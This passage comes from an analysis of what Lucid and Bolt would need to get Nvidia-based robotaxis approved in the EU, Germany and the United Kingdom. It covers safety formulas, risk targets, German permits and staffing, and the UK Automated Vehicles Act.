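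- v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second, that is, how much faster the robotaxi is travelling than the other vehicle.
- β is the robotaxi's maximum braking, which the regulation sets at 6 m/s² when all passengers wear seat belts.
- ρ is the time the ADS needs to start emergency braking, set at 0.1 seconds.
- τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force, set at 0.3 seconds.

The first term is the time margin needed to remove the speed difference by braking. The other two account for the delay before the brakes work fully. τ is halved because the car is already slowing while the braking force builds up.

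Suppose a Bolt robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h and a car at 30 km/h moves in front of it. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The limit is 5.56/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 0.71 seconds, which at that closing speed is a gap of 4 metres. If the gap is at least 4 metres, the robotaxi must avoid the other car, provided that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. If the gap is smaller, a collision does not by itself mean that the robotaxi has failed.

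If passengers are standing or have not fastened their seat belts, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², since a harder stop could injure them. It also shortens τ to 0.12 seconds. The limit then rises to 1.32 seconds, or a gap of just over 7 metres, so the robotaxi would not be required to avoid cars that it could have avoided with belted passengers. An authority will probably want to know how the car detects an unfastened belt and whether it will set off anyway.

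At junctions, a driver who has priority should not normally have to brake for the robotaxi. Where dense traffic makes this unrealistic, the regulation still sets a minimum margin, which assumes that the driver reacts within 1.5 seconds (ρ) and brakes gently at 3 m/s² (β). A driver approaching the crossing point at speed v_c can then stop in time if the time to collision is at least v_c / (2β) + ρ. At 50 km/h this is 3.8 seconds, or 53 metres. When the robotaxi turns into a lane ahead of faster traffic, the other driver only has to slow to the robotaxi's speed, so the minimum time to collision is (v_a − v_e) / (2β) + ρ, where v_a is the speed of the approaching vehicle and v_e that of the robotaxi.

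The rules for pedestrians are simpler. At up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and any cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the ADS need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h that hit a child who stepped out from behind a parked van at 30 km/h would meet this requirement. With the braking values from the cut-in formula, it would need about 14 metres to slow that much and 20 metres to stop. A careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the van. The regulation also requires the ADS to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but it sets no numerical threshold, so the authority has to judge whether the car is cautious enough.

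A successful cut-in test shows that one car with one software version detected a particular target and braked in time on a particular surface. The authority varies the speeds, positions and road curvature, which makes it harder for a developer to tune the software to the test. The applicant has to argue that the car is safe in conditions that nobody tests. Track results also provide little evidence of how often the car will meet a dangerous situation in Madrid, or whether it would recognise a person carrying a mattress.

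### How safe is safe enough?

The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. For a robotaxi, Ciuffo and colleagues suggest in the 2024 guidance that the comparison should be with a taxi. The applicant has to show that the ADS does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so being exceptionally good at following other cars could not make up for extra danger to cyclists.

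A footnote in the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as an example of a safety target. The figure is based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries across the EU, and the manufacturer may propose another measure. Because the target is set per hour, it allows five deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 20 km/h in a city, but one at 100 km/h on a motorway. If 25,000 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, they could meet the target and still be involved in about nine deaths a year.

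Ciuffo and colleagues also criticise the figure for not separating careful drivers from drunk or reckless ones and for not accounting for the kind of road. They suggest that manufacturers could choose a stricter threshold to compensate, and note that the public may tolerate fewer crashes from automated cars than from human drivers.

Test driving alone could not show that Lucid meets such a target. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one death in ten million hours, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars running ten hours a day would take 82 years. At the same daily hours, one full year's batch under the small-series limit of 1,500 cars a year would take five and a half years, and a fleet of 25,000 would take four months. Bolt could collect this evidence quickly only after putting the cars on the road. A major software change could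 also make the earlier hours less relevant.

Developers reply that they don't have to wait for deaths in order to estimate how likely they are. The 2024 guidance describes several ways to do this:

- The developer can simulate dangerous situations and weight each result by how often the situation occurs in the ODD. A cut-in that happens once in 1,000 hours and proves fatal once in a million cases would add 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, or 1% of the example target. 

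- It can replay recorded trips with the current software and estimate how many collisions would have followed.
- It can break a rare failure into more common ones and measure those. If a camera and a radar each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million.

These methods make the problem manageable, but each depends on an assumption that needs its own evidence. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that simulation results are valid only if the developer has described the scenarios and the system's weaknesses accurately and completely. The calculation for the camera and radar fails if heavy rain affects both at once. Lucid could also measure injuries or minor collisions, which happen often enough to count much sooner, but a car with fewer minor collisions will not necessarily cause fewer deaths. The authority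 will therefore have to approve the car on a reasoned estimate, and data from the road will later show how accurate that estimate was.

### The safety case under UN Regulation No 185

UN Regulation No 185 centres on a structured argument called a safety case, but the regulation cannot yet replace the EU rules for this purpose. A parallel UN text for countries without type approval, such as the United States, takes the same approach and sets no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The EU regulation sets no binding accident rate either.

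The parallel UNECE draft sets the standard at the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This sounds stricter than the EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles, whose average includes bad drivers. In practice the difference may be small, because the EU regulation also directs manufacturers to consider data on careful drivers where such data exist.

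Both systems require evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, but the EU regulation also sets detailed numerical requirements and a minimum list of tests. Lucid could organise its EU file as a safety case from the start, linking each test result to the claim it supports, and reuse most of the file later.

The UN rules still have gaps. According to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation No 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. In September 2026, governments were still revising the guidance on how to apply the rules, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

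### Cybersecurity and the AI Act

The ADS must also comply with UN Regulation No 155 on cybersecurity. The applicant needs a cybersecurity approval for the vehicle and a certificate for the company's cybersecurity management system, and enters both numbers in the ADS file. UN Regulation No 156 requires equivalent approvals for software updates. The safety analysis has to consider how an attack could affect driving, so Lucid cannot leave cybersecurity to a separate team and attach the certificate at the end.

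Thousands of cars in a robotaxi fleet share the same software and remote connections, so an attacker who found one weakness might be able to stop cars across several cities at once. Ciuffo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the EU had limited experience of evaluating the residual risk from attacks on automated driving systems. In October 2026 the Commission proposed adding to the UN rules an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

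The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not require a separate approval for the ADS. Article 2 excludes AI systems in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Any such requirement would therefore apply to Lucid through vehicle law, and the same approval authority would check compliance. Other AI in the service can still fall under the Act directly. A voice assistant, for example, may have to make clear to passengers that they are not talking to a person.

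### Who answers for Nvidia's software

Nvidia cannot obtain one certificate for Alpamayo and let every carmaker use it, because cars differ in their brakes, sensor positions and blind spots. If Lucid applies for approval, it remains responsible for the safety of the automated driving system throughout the system's life.

The 2022 version of point 5.7 of Annex III, Part 2, required manufacturers to make arrangements with their suppliers. In March 2026 the European Commission extended it to any organisation involved in the development, manufacturing or "in-use deployment" of the ADS, including service providers. The manufacturer must use contracts, defined interfaces or a quality system to ensure that the safety management requirements are met across these organisations. These requirements include documented development, communication between safety teams and regular independent audits.

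Nvidia clearly falls within this rule, and Bolt now appears to as well, because it will help tune the software and will run the cars. The text is less clear about Bolt's daily work, because it covers deployment but exempts "vehicle related aspects like 'operation'" from part of the requirements. Lucid should ask its approval authority how much of Bolt's control room the audit will cover.

The commercial arrangement makes this harder. Lucid would need enforceable rights to secure access for inspectors, to be told promptly about defects and to have Nvidia fix them. A contract between Bolt and Nvidia alone would not give Lucid those rights, so the three companies will probably need a joint agreement. Nvidia may resist opening its most valuable code to assessors, although the regulation lets them inspect confidential material on Nvidia's premises.

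Even with Nvidia chosen, Lucid cannot complete much of the file until the companies have adapted Alpamayo to Europe. The table separates what Lucid can prepare now from what depends on the European version.

| Part of the file | What Lucid can prepare now | What needs the European software |
|---|---|---|
| ADS description | Sensors, computers, backup brakes and steering | How the system perceives traffic and makes decisions |
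| ODD | A list of intended cities and roads, with Bolt | The speeds, weather and areas the ADS can handle |
| Minimal risk condition | Braking and steering that remain after a fault | When the car stops and how it chooses a place |
| Remote intervention | Cameras, call button and door release | The situations in which the car asks for help |
| Data recording | Storage and protection in a crash | The software events that trigger an entry |
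| Safety evidence | Brake tests and a simulation model of the car | Scenario results and the comparison with taxis |
| Operating manual | Charging and mechanical maintenance | Restrictions on use and responses to ADS failures |
| Safety management system | Lucid's own processes and draft contracts | Records showing that the partners followed them |

The planned drives in Madrid can help with the right-hand column. The regulation calls for applicants to support their assumptions about traffic with evidence such as data collection campaigns, and recordings from Madrid would show how local drivers merge or how often pedestrians cross against the lights. They would show how Alpamayo performs only if the software was running during the drives, at least in the background. Given the dates for the drives and the car, a complete file looks unlikely before 2028.

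## Getting permission to operate in Germany

German law has allowed driverless cars on public roads since 2021, but only within areas that an authority has approved. Bolt counts Germany among its key markets after Spain, so the companies will probably need this approval early.

The basic rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (StVG). They come from a government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, which aimed to move driverless cars from testing into regular operation. The details are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022). Parliament last amended it in May 2026 through the Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*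 (2026), which changed only the ordinance's section on test permits.

Regular operation takes three steps. The manufacturer asks the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, for an operating permit for the vehicle. The keeper, meaning the company that runs the car at its own expense, then asks a state authority to approve the area where the car will drive. Finally, the keeper registers each car. Bolt would be the keeper if it owns and operates the fleet, as it intends.

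| | Operating permit | Operating area | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Manufacturer, probably Lucid | Keeper, probably Bolt | Keeper, probably Bolt |
| Who decides | KBA | The authority responsible under state law, and the federal motorway company for its own roads | Registration office |
| Main documents | Safety and cybersecurity concepts, operating manual, functional description, test scenarios | Digital map, KBA's permit, proof of remote control, staff records | Both approvals and proof of insurance |
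| Deadline and fee in the AFGBV | None | None | None |
| Main grounds for refusal | The car misses a technical requirement or endangers people | Unsuitable roads, added danger, unqualified staff, other public interests | A missing approval or no insurance |

The first two steps are hard to plan because they have no deadlines. Under general administrative law, an applicant can usually go to court if an authority has not decided within three months and has no good reason for the delay. But few companies would want to sue an authority they will have to deal with for years.

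### KBA's operating permit

Lucid's application would contain much of the material that the EU requires for approval of the ADS. Lucid must also declare that the car will keep meeting the requirements as its sensors and other parts age. It has to supply other evidence that the car copes with conditions that nobody can reproduce in a test. KBA consults the Federal Office for Information Security on cybersecurity, and Lucid has to lend it a car free of charge so it can check whether the promised protections are in place.

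KBA selects test scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue. The tests must include drives in real traffic, which KBA supplements with simulations and track tests. Lucid's hazard analysis will list dangerous situations, and the testers must at least simulate each one with three or more sets of values for variables such as speed and distance.

Some of the German test criteria are stricter than the EU's. The formula for a car that cuts in is the same, but the German rules assume that pedestrians cross at up to 7 km/h and cyclists at up to 25 km/h, compared with 5 and 15 km/h in the EU regulation. The robotaxi must avoid hitting these pedestrians and cyclists over its whole speed range. The higher cyclist speed is realistic, since an ordinary e-bike's motor assists the rider up to 25 km/h.

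The German rules for junctions are sometimes more lenient than the EU's. They require the robotaxi to stay more than three seconds from a possible collision with a vehicle that has priority, whatever that vehicle's speed. The EU's minimum rises with speed and exceeds three seconds above about 32 km/h. Lucid would therefore have to design for the EU rule at junctions with faster traffic and for the German rule for cyclists. A manufacturer may depart from the German values if it documents good reasons.

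The overall standard is also higher. The test under EU law is whether the car is more dangerous than a comparable vehicle with a human driver, while the German test cases must be capable of showing that it is *safer*. KBA may grant the permit only if the car neither impairs the safety and flow of traffic nor endangers life or limb. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom objects to this wording because no activity is free of risk. It argues that the ordinance should require the absence of *unreasonable* risk, as international standards do. That seems right as a matter of drafting, because no car could meet the current requirement if KBA took it literally.

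The StVG also requires the system to give human life priority over property when an accident is unavoidable. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, pointed out that reliably distinguishing people from objects still takes a great deal of technical effort, and suggested allowing solutions that depend on the car's speed.

Germany also requires some means of manual control. A car without a steering wheel can comply if a person standing within six metres can steer it at walking pace with a handheld device. It needs a driver's seat to be driven manually any faster than that. A dual-mode Lucid should meet this requirement.

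The German government told parliament in 2023 that KBA issues the permit for vehicles, not projects, so Lucid could supply the same approved car to more than one German operator. Lucid would need KBA's consent before anyone used a modified version, and each operator would still need its own approval for an operating area.

### How the permit relates to EU approval

The ordinance does not affect Regulation 2018/858, the EU's basic law on vehicle approval, so KBA's permit does not replace EU approval of the vehicle. The two applications overlap so much that Lucid has a good reason to choose KBA as its EU approval authority too, because KBA could then examine most of the evidence only once. But a refusal by KBA would then hurt Lucid well beyond Germany.

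If Lucid instead got its permit from another authority, such as the Dutch RDW, Bolt could ask KBA to recognise it. KBA must treat a permit from another country in the EU or the European Economic Area as equal to its own if the foreign authority applied an equivalent standard. The permit must also describe the kind of area in which the car can drive itself.

The ordinance does not make clear whether an EU approval of the ADS would qualify. The German clause refers to a foreign permit for the *operation* of a driverless car, whereas the EU approval certifies the technology and leaves operation to each country. Even if KBA read the clause broadly, it would compare the tests, and the fast cyclist could be an obstacle. Lucid might reply that EU law lets Germany restrict where the car drives but not repeat another authority's technical examination. Lucid should ask KBA before choosing where to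 file.

The ordinance also leaves unclear whether a German permit would let Bolt exceed the EU's small-series limit. The ordinance sets no limit of its own, and KBA can issue a general permit for a whole production series. But the underlying car still needs approval under EU law, which is currently limited to small series for cars with an ADS.

Section 1h of the StVG offers one possible way around this. It covers automated and autonomous functions that a manufacturer builds into a car for later activation. KBA can approve the activation for Germany if the car meets technical requirements it sets. In theory, Lucid could deliver Midsize cars under unlimited EU approval for human drivers, and KBA could then approve their conversion to driverless operation.

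Relying on "later activation" would be risky for a large fleet. The EU now has its own rules for approving an ADS, and other governments or the European Commission could see thousands of purpose-built robotaxis approved this way as an attempt to avoid them. The approval would also be valid only in Germany. At least one supplier, AUMOVIO, wants the law changed to extend approval to large series, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens beim Automatisierten und Autonomen Fahren*, 2025). Bolt should assume the EU limit applies until KBA tells it otherwise in writing.

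### Approval of the operating area

The operating area is a specific set of streets. Bolt would map them and submit the map to the authority responsible in that state. Each of Germany's 16 states chooses its own authority.

In its application, Bolt must explain the purpose of the service and the conditions in which the cars will run. It must attach KBA's permit and declare that it has the required staff and facilities. It must also submit certificates of conduct and extracts from the driving licence register for the people responsible for maintenance and supervision. Finally, it must prove that the technical supervisor can switch off the ADS or release a manoeuvre at any time and anywhere in the area.

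That last proof could be difficult in a tunnel or on a street with poor mobile reception, and such places might have to be left out of the operating area. Bitkom complains that "at all times" is too vague, because even a robust connection drops briefly when it switches between networks. It wants the law to accept backup systems that cover these interruptions.

The authority then checks four things:

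- KBA's permit shows that the car can handle the driving in this area.
- The roads meet the technical needs stated in the permit.
- The cars do not impair traffic or put people at significantly greater risk than ordinary local traffic does.
- No other public interest, such as protection from noise or air pollution, stands in the way.

The responsible authority may hire experts for this or require Bolt to pay for further reports. It must consult the municipality concerned, unless the municipality is itself the responsible authority. Under this form of consultation, called *Benehmen*, the authority must take the city's view into account but does not need its consent. A city therefore has no veto at this stage, although its objections about a particular street could lead to conditions or a smaller operating area.

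A single service in Berlin could need decisions from several bodies. The city's airport is just across the state border in Brandenburg, so a service to it from the city centre would need decisions from authorities in both states, and each would have to consult the other first. If the cars used the motorway, the federal motorway company would also have to decide whether to allow them there.

One approval can cover several identical cars. The authority may add conditions at any time, including an initial ban on carrying passengers, so Bolt could have an approved area and still have to run its cars empty at first. The approval does not entitle Bolt to have the streets kept open or unchanged. If roadworks make a route temporarily unsuitable, the authority can suspend the approval unless Bolt shows that the cars can still drive there safely.

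### Why industry wants one authority

Bitkom mainly complains that states and municipalities interpret these rules differently, so companies face different requirements and long waits and can't plan a national service. It wants every state to apply the assessment guideline published in the federal transport gazette in 2024, and KBA to take over the decision later. Volkswagen's software company CARIAD also wants a rule that applies across the states and an affordable procedure for operating areas, according to Lobbyregister's *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen* (2025).

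Expanding a service would be awkward under the present rules. The ordinance does not make clear whether the authority would have to repeat the full examination if Bolt wanted to add a few neighbouring streets in Munich. Bitkom proposes requiring only a notification when the new streets fall within KBA's permit. It also objects that a local authority can commission a new assessment of abilities KBA has already tested, and it wants local checks to cover only the roads.

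There is a reasonable case for local approval. KBA can judge how the car handles a type of crossing, but the local authority is more likely to know that children use a particular crossing on their way to school or that a market closes the road on Saturdays. The criteria in the ordinance reflect this division, since they compare the risk with local traffic and include interests such as noise. Under the constitution, the states also normally carry out federal law.

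The states have not always defended that role. According to a 2021 Bundestag document, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, asked to remove the wording that gave them the power to approve operating areas. Even under Bitkom's proposal, KBA would consult the local authorities. A common procedure with a quick way to add streets would solve most of the problem, whoever gives the approval.

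The May 2026 amendment did not address these complaints. A broader reform may follow, since the developer MOTOR Ai registered in April to lobby on a revision of the autonomous driving law and the AFGBV, according to Lobbyregister's *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2026).

### Registration ties each car to an area

Registration is the simplest step, but it limits how freely Bolt can move its fleet. The office enters both approvals in each car's registration certificate. To move 50 cars from Munich to Hamburg for a trade fair, Bolt would need an approved area in Hamburg and changes to 50 certificates. If a car no longer has an approved area, Bolt must take it out of service immediately.

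Extending the operating area within one city can require the same paperwork. Bitkom warns that operators may have to change the certificates of a whole fleet at once, and suggests keeping the area approval in a separate document. Bolt could reduce the work by applying for a large area at the start, but that would take longer to assess and include more streets that could lead to a refusal.

### What Lucid and Bolt would each have to do

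German law gives the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor separate duties. The keeper is responsible for most of the daily work. If Lucid applies for the permit and Bolt runs the fleet, they would divide the work as follows.

| Area | Lucid as manufacturer | Bolt as keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Analyses hazards, tests the ADS and writes the operating manual | Follows the manual and documents its own instructions |
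| Maintenance | Supplies repair and maintenance information | Carries out or commissions all regular checks |
| Training | Trains Bolt's supervisors and maintenance staff | Employs qualified people and reports changes to the authority |
| Remote supervision | Builds the functions for releasing manoeuvres and switching off the ADS | Provides the control room and appoints the supervisor |
| Data | Builds a secure memory into the car | Ensures that the required data are stored and available to the authorities |

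Every day before service, Bolt must take each car on a short test drive and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, suspension, electronics and sensors. Every 90 days, the car needs a full inspection as set out in the manual. Every six months, it must pass the general roadworthiness test, which a new private car in Germany first needs after three years.

The people responsible for the checks need training from the manufacturer and either a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics or an engineering or technician's qualification with three years' experience. The ordinance requires "each person" who carries out the checks to be suitable, so a strict authority might expect a master mechanic to do the daily checks. Bitkom wants to admit trained mechatronics technicians and replace the test drive with the car's self-diagnosis. It also considers the fixed 90-day interval unnecessary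 because the car monitors itself constantly. Self-diagnosis can't find every fault, but an operator with good records could reasonably argue for longer intervals.

The car must store data when the supervisor intervenes, when it has an accident or near miss, when it swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, and when a fault disturbs its operation. The 13 categories of data include position, speed, weather, network quality and any command from outside. Only KBA and the responsible authority may use the data for supervision under the ordinance. The data also matter for liability after a crash.

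### The technical supervisor and the stopped car

The technical supervisor must be a natural person, so Bolt cannot appoint a contracting company to the role. The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence and no more than three penalty points. Bitkom regards an engineering degree as poor evidence that somebody can work safely with a particular automated driving system. It favours letting an organisation hold the role and assign the tasks to suitable staff.

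The present rules already allow a supervisor to use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the vehicle trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and they must pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street and a Bolt car stops behind it in a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must contact the passengers, find out why the car stopped and decide whether the stop was necessary. The automated driving system might suggest crossing a solid line to drive around the van. If the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the system checks the traffic again and must stay stopped if moving would endanger anyone. The supervisor records the result.

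A defect costs more to deal with because Bolt needs staff near the cars as well as in the control room. The supervisor or a qualified assistant has to drive the car manually until the fault is repaired. If the stopped car endangers traffic, Bolt must remove it from the road immediately and investigate afterwards. Bitkom argues that parking it safely at the roadside should be enough, as it is for an ordinary car.

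### Staffing a fleet of 500 cars

Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport did not limit how many cars one supervisor can oversee. Bolt would have to propose a number and convince the authority that its staff could respond in time.

If 500 cars run 20 hours a day, seven days a week, and each person in the control room looks after 25 of them, Bolt would need 20 people on duty at a time, or 2,800 working hours a week. If a full-time employee is available for an average of 30 hours a week after holidays, illness and training, Bolt would need about 93 employees. The result depends mainly on the assumed number of cars per person.

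| Cars per person (assumption) | People on duty | Hours per week | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 7,000 | 233 |
| 25 | 20 | 2,800 | 93 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,400 | 47 |

Suppose each car asks for help once every five hours and each request takes six minutes, including the record. One person handling requests from 25 cars would be busy for half of every hour on average. With 50 cars, that person would have no free time, and passengers would often have to wait. The workload would be higher still at the worst moments, such as when a power cut switches off the traffic lights and stops dozens of cars at once.

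Not all of these employees would have to be engineers. If the authority accepted one engineer supervising every four assistants, Bolt would need about 19 engineers and 75 assistants. It would have to report each new employee to the authority and include the required certificates.

At an assumed 20 minutes per car, the daily checks would take 167 hours and require 39 people. The 90-day inspections, about 2,030 a year at four hours each, would require another five. Bolt would therefore need roughly 137 people for supervision and checks, not counting staff to clean, charge or recover the cars.

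An ordinary taxi company running the same cars for the same hours would need more than 2,300 drivers. There is still an economic case for robotaxis under the German rules, but they replace drivers with a smaller number of control room staff, who are harder to find. At the same ratio, a German fleet of 5,000 cars would need about 930 of these staff, and Lucid would have to train them all.

### Testing is a separate permit

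KBA also issues test permits under section 1i of the StVG. A permit normally lasts up to four years, and KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met. The keeper must submit a development plan, and the car must have an ordinary type approval or individual approval before the developer adds the driving functions. Bitkom says this approval requirement excludes vehicles designed to be driverless from the start. A modified Lucid would meet it more easily.

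A test car can be registered without an approved operating area, but somebody on site must supervise the ADS and be able to override it. Since the 2026 amendment, KBA can also exempt tests from the general vehicle construction rules. Bitkom had supported this change because developers previously had to apply to several offices. But KBA cannot use its exemption power to waive the section of the AFGBV that requires a supervisor on site.

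Germany's test permit therefore does not cover cars without an employee on board. A company can test these only after it has obtained the operating permit and the area approval, when it is already supposed to be ready for regular service. Bitkom proposes allowing driverless tests between those two approvals, and later under the test permit itself with a closed group of users. This would give authorities better evidence, because passengers behave differently when no employee is watching them.

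Bitkom says that developers can carry passengers during tests, but that authorities usually treat these passengers as a group chosen in advance. It wants developers to be able to carry people who have not registered beforehand, because they are more likely to create the awkward situations a public service has to handle.

### MOIA, Waymo and Uber

Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA has tested driverless technology in Hamburg with safety drivers for several years. In June 2025 it presented the production version of its electric van, the ID. Buzz AD, and said it aimed for approval in 2026. Volkswagen offers the van, driving system and fleet software as a package. This package suits the German rules because the keeper depends on the manufacturer for the manual, the training and much of the evidence.

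When Waymo announced its Munich service in August 2026, it still needed regulatory approvals. Hesse (2026) reported in *Waymo bringt Robotaxis nach Deutschland* that employees would first drive the cars manually to make detailed maps, and that tests with trained staff would follow. Waymo wants to open the service to the public towards the end of 2027. Munich would be its first city in the EU, according to Autohaus' *Fahrerlose Taxis in München*.

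Uber began a pilot in Munich on 18 November 2026 with Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving systems, as reported in dpa-AFX's *München wird zum Robotaxi-Labor* (2026). People can book free rides in the north of the city, but a safety employee is on board, according to Abendzeitung's *München wird zum europäischen Robotaxi-Testfeld* (2026).

Waymo plans to launch about 16 months after its announcement, with a system that has already completed more than 20 million rides. Bolt and Lucid still have to adapt their software to Europe and bring the Midsize car into production. They could save time by starting German tests with another Lucid model, but KBA would still have to approve the final car. A complete safety file looks unlikely before 2028, and neither KBA nor the state authorities have a fixed deadline, so Bolt's first driverless ride in Germany seems more likely in 2029 than in 2028.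 Bolt would also need a licence under the Passenger Transport Act to charge for rides.

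## Getting permission to operate in the United Kingdom

British law has allowed taxi services with nobody at the wheel since May 2026, but London's first robotaxis still carry a driver. Bolt already runs a ride-hailing business in Britain. To make part of that business driverless, Lucid and Bolt need British approval for the car, an official finding that the car can drive itself, and a permit for the service. In London they also need the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority.

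### Why EU approval is not enough

Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) set up its own type-approval scheme after the UK left the EU. An EU certificate does not entitle Bolt to register a fleet there, so Lucid would have to apply to the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the British approval authority. The car would need headlamps for driving on the left and a speedometer that shows miles per hour, and safety drivers would probably want the wheel on the right. Lucid could reuse many of its test results because both schemes draw on the same UN regulations.

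The driving software needs more new evidence because the Madrid recordings will come from a city where traffic keeps right. In London, the car must take roundabouts clockwise and turn right across oncoming traffic.

Northern Ireland still applies EU vehicle rules under post-Brexit trade arrangements, so an EU approval should be valid there. But the British schemes for self-driving vehicles and driverless passenger services do not extend to Northern Ireland, so Bolt could register the cars in Belfast but would have no comparable permit to apply for.

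Lucid should also keep the steering wheel. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get British approval for now, because the approval rules do not yet cover them.

### What the Automated Vehicles Act requires

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* in May 2024. Part 1 creates the permanent system for self-driving cars, but the government still has to bring most of it into force.

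The system starts with a self-driving test. A car passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances in question. A car could therefore pass for central London by day but not for country lanes in snow. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

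A car drives "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. Staff in Bolt's control room could send guidance to a car stuck behind a lorry, but a car that is safe only because someone is watching the video, ready to brake, would not meet the definition.

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car that satisfies the test, individually or as a type. The authorisation states where and when the car may drive itself and whether it needs a "user in charge", a person in the car who can take over. Bolt's robotaxis would need authorisation for journeys without a user in charge.

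Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The company must make sure the vehicle continues to satisfy the test. For journeys without a user in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems. Both companies must be reputable, financially sound and competent.

The minister must judge safety by a published statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second if its robotaxis drove as well as good taxi drivers but drew most of their passengers from the Underground, because the extra traffic could cause more crashes overall.

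Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect.

| Part of the system | Position in early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| APS permits for passenger services | In force | Regulations on fees |
| Fines for breaching an APS permit | Not in force | A start date |
| Statement of safety principles | Not in effect | Approval by both Houses |
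| Vehicle authorisation and self-driving entities | Not in force | Regulations on requirements and procedure |
| Licences for operators without a user in charge | Not in force | Regulations to create the scheme |

The permit provisions took effect on 15 May 2026, except for the civil sanctions and some administrative details, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The 12 June version of the official legislation website still listed all of Part 1 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The government intends to complete the system in the second half of 2027, but Parliament has a lot to approve before then, so a delay to 2028 would not be surprising.

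### Trial, pilot and full authorisation

The British government uses "trial" when there is a safety driver and "pilot" when there is none, but news reports often use the two words interchangeably.

| | Trial | Pilot | Full authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Yes | No | No |
| Approval of the driving system | None specifically for self-driving | Special order and official listing | Authorisation under the 2024 Act |
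| Permission to carry paying passengers | Ordinary taxi or private-hire licences, or an APS permit | APS permit | APS permit |
| Likely length of an APS permit | Case by case | 12 to 18 months | Up to five years |
| Available | Now | Now | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

A developer can start a trial quickly. Under the government's code of practice, it does not need a permit or approval for the trial itself, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*. It does need a roadworthy, insured vehicle and a driver or operator ready to take control, and it must obey the ordinary law. Transport for London has no say in whether a company tests on London's roads.

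A driverless pilot takes considerably more work:

1. Lucid obtains British vehicle approval, and Bolt registers the cars.
2. The applicant asks VCA for a vehicle special order, which exempts the cars from rules they cannot meet. One such rule forbids leaving a vehicle unattended.
3. The minister lists the cars under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as capable of safely driving themselves. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable.
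4. Bolt obtains an APS permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which acts for the minister.

VCA and DVSA can work in parallel. Much like an EU approval authority, VCA carries out an audit, reviews the safety case and runs spot tests. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport based this assessment on a draft of what became UN Regulation No 185, so a safety case that Lucid prepared for the UN rules would be useful in the UK before the EU accepts it for robotaxis.

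DVSA assesses the operator by visiting its control room, and expects background checks on staff, a plan for working hours and arrangements for power cuts. Remote staff may only advise the driving system. In each incident plan, Bolt would have to explain how firefighters can stop the car from moving, open it and find its high-voltage parts.

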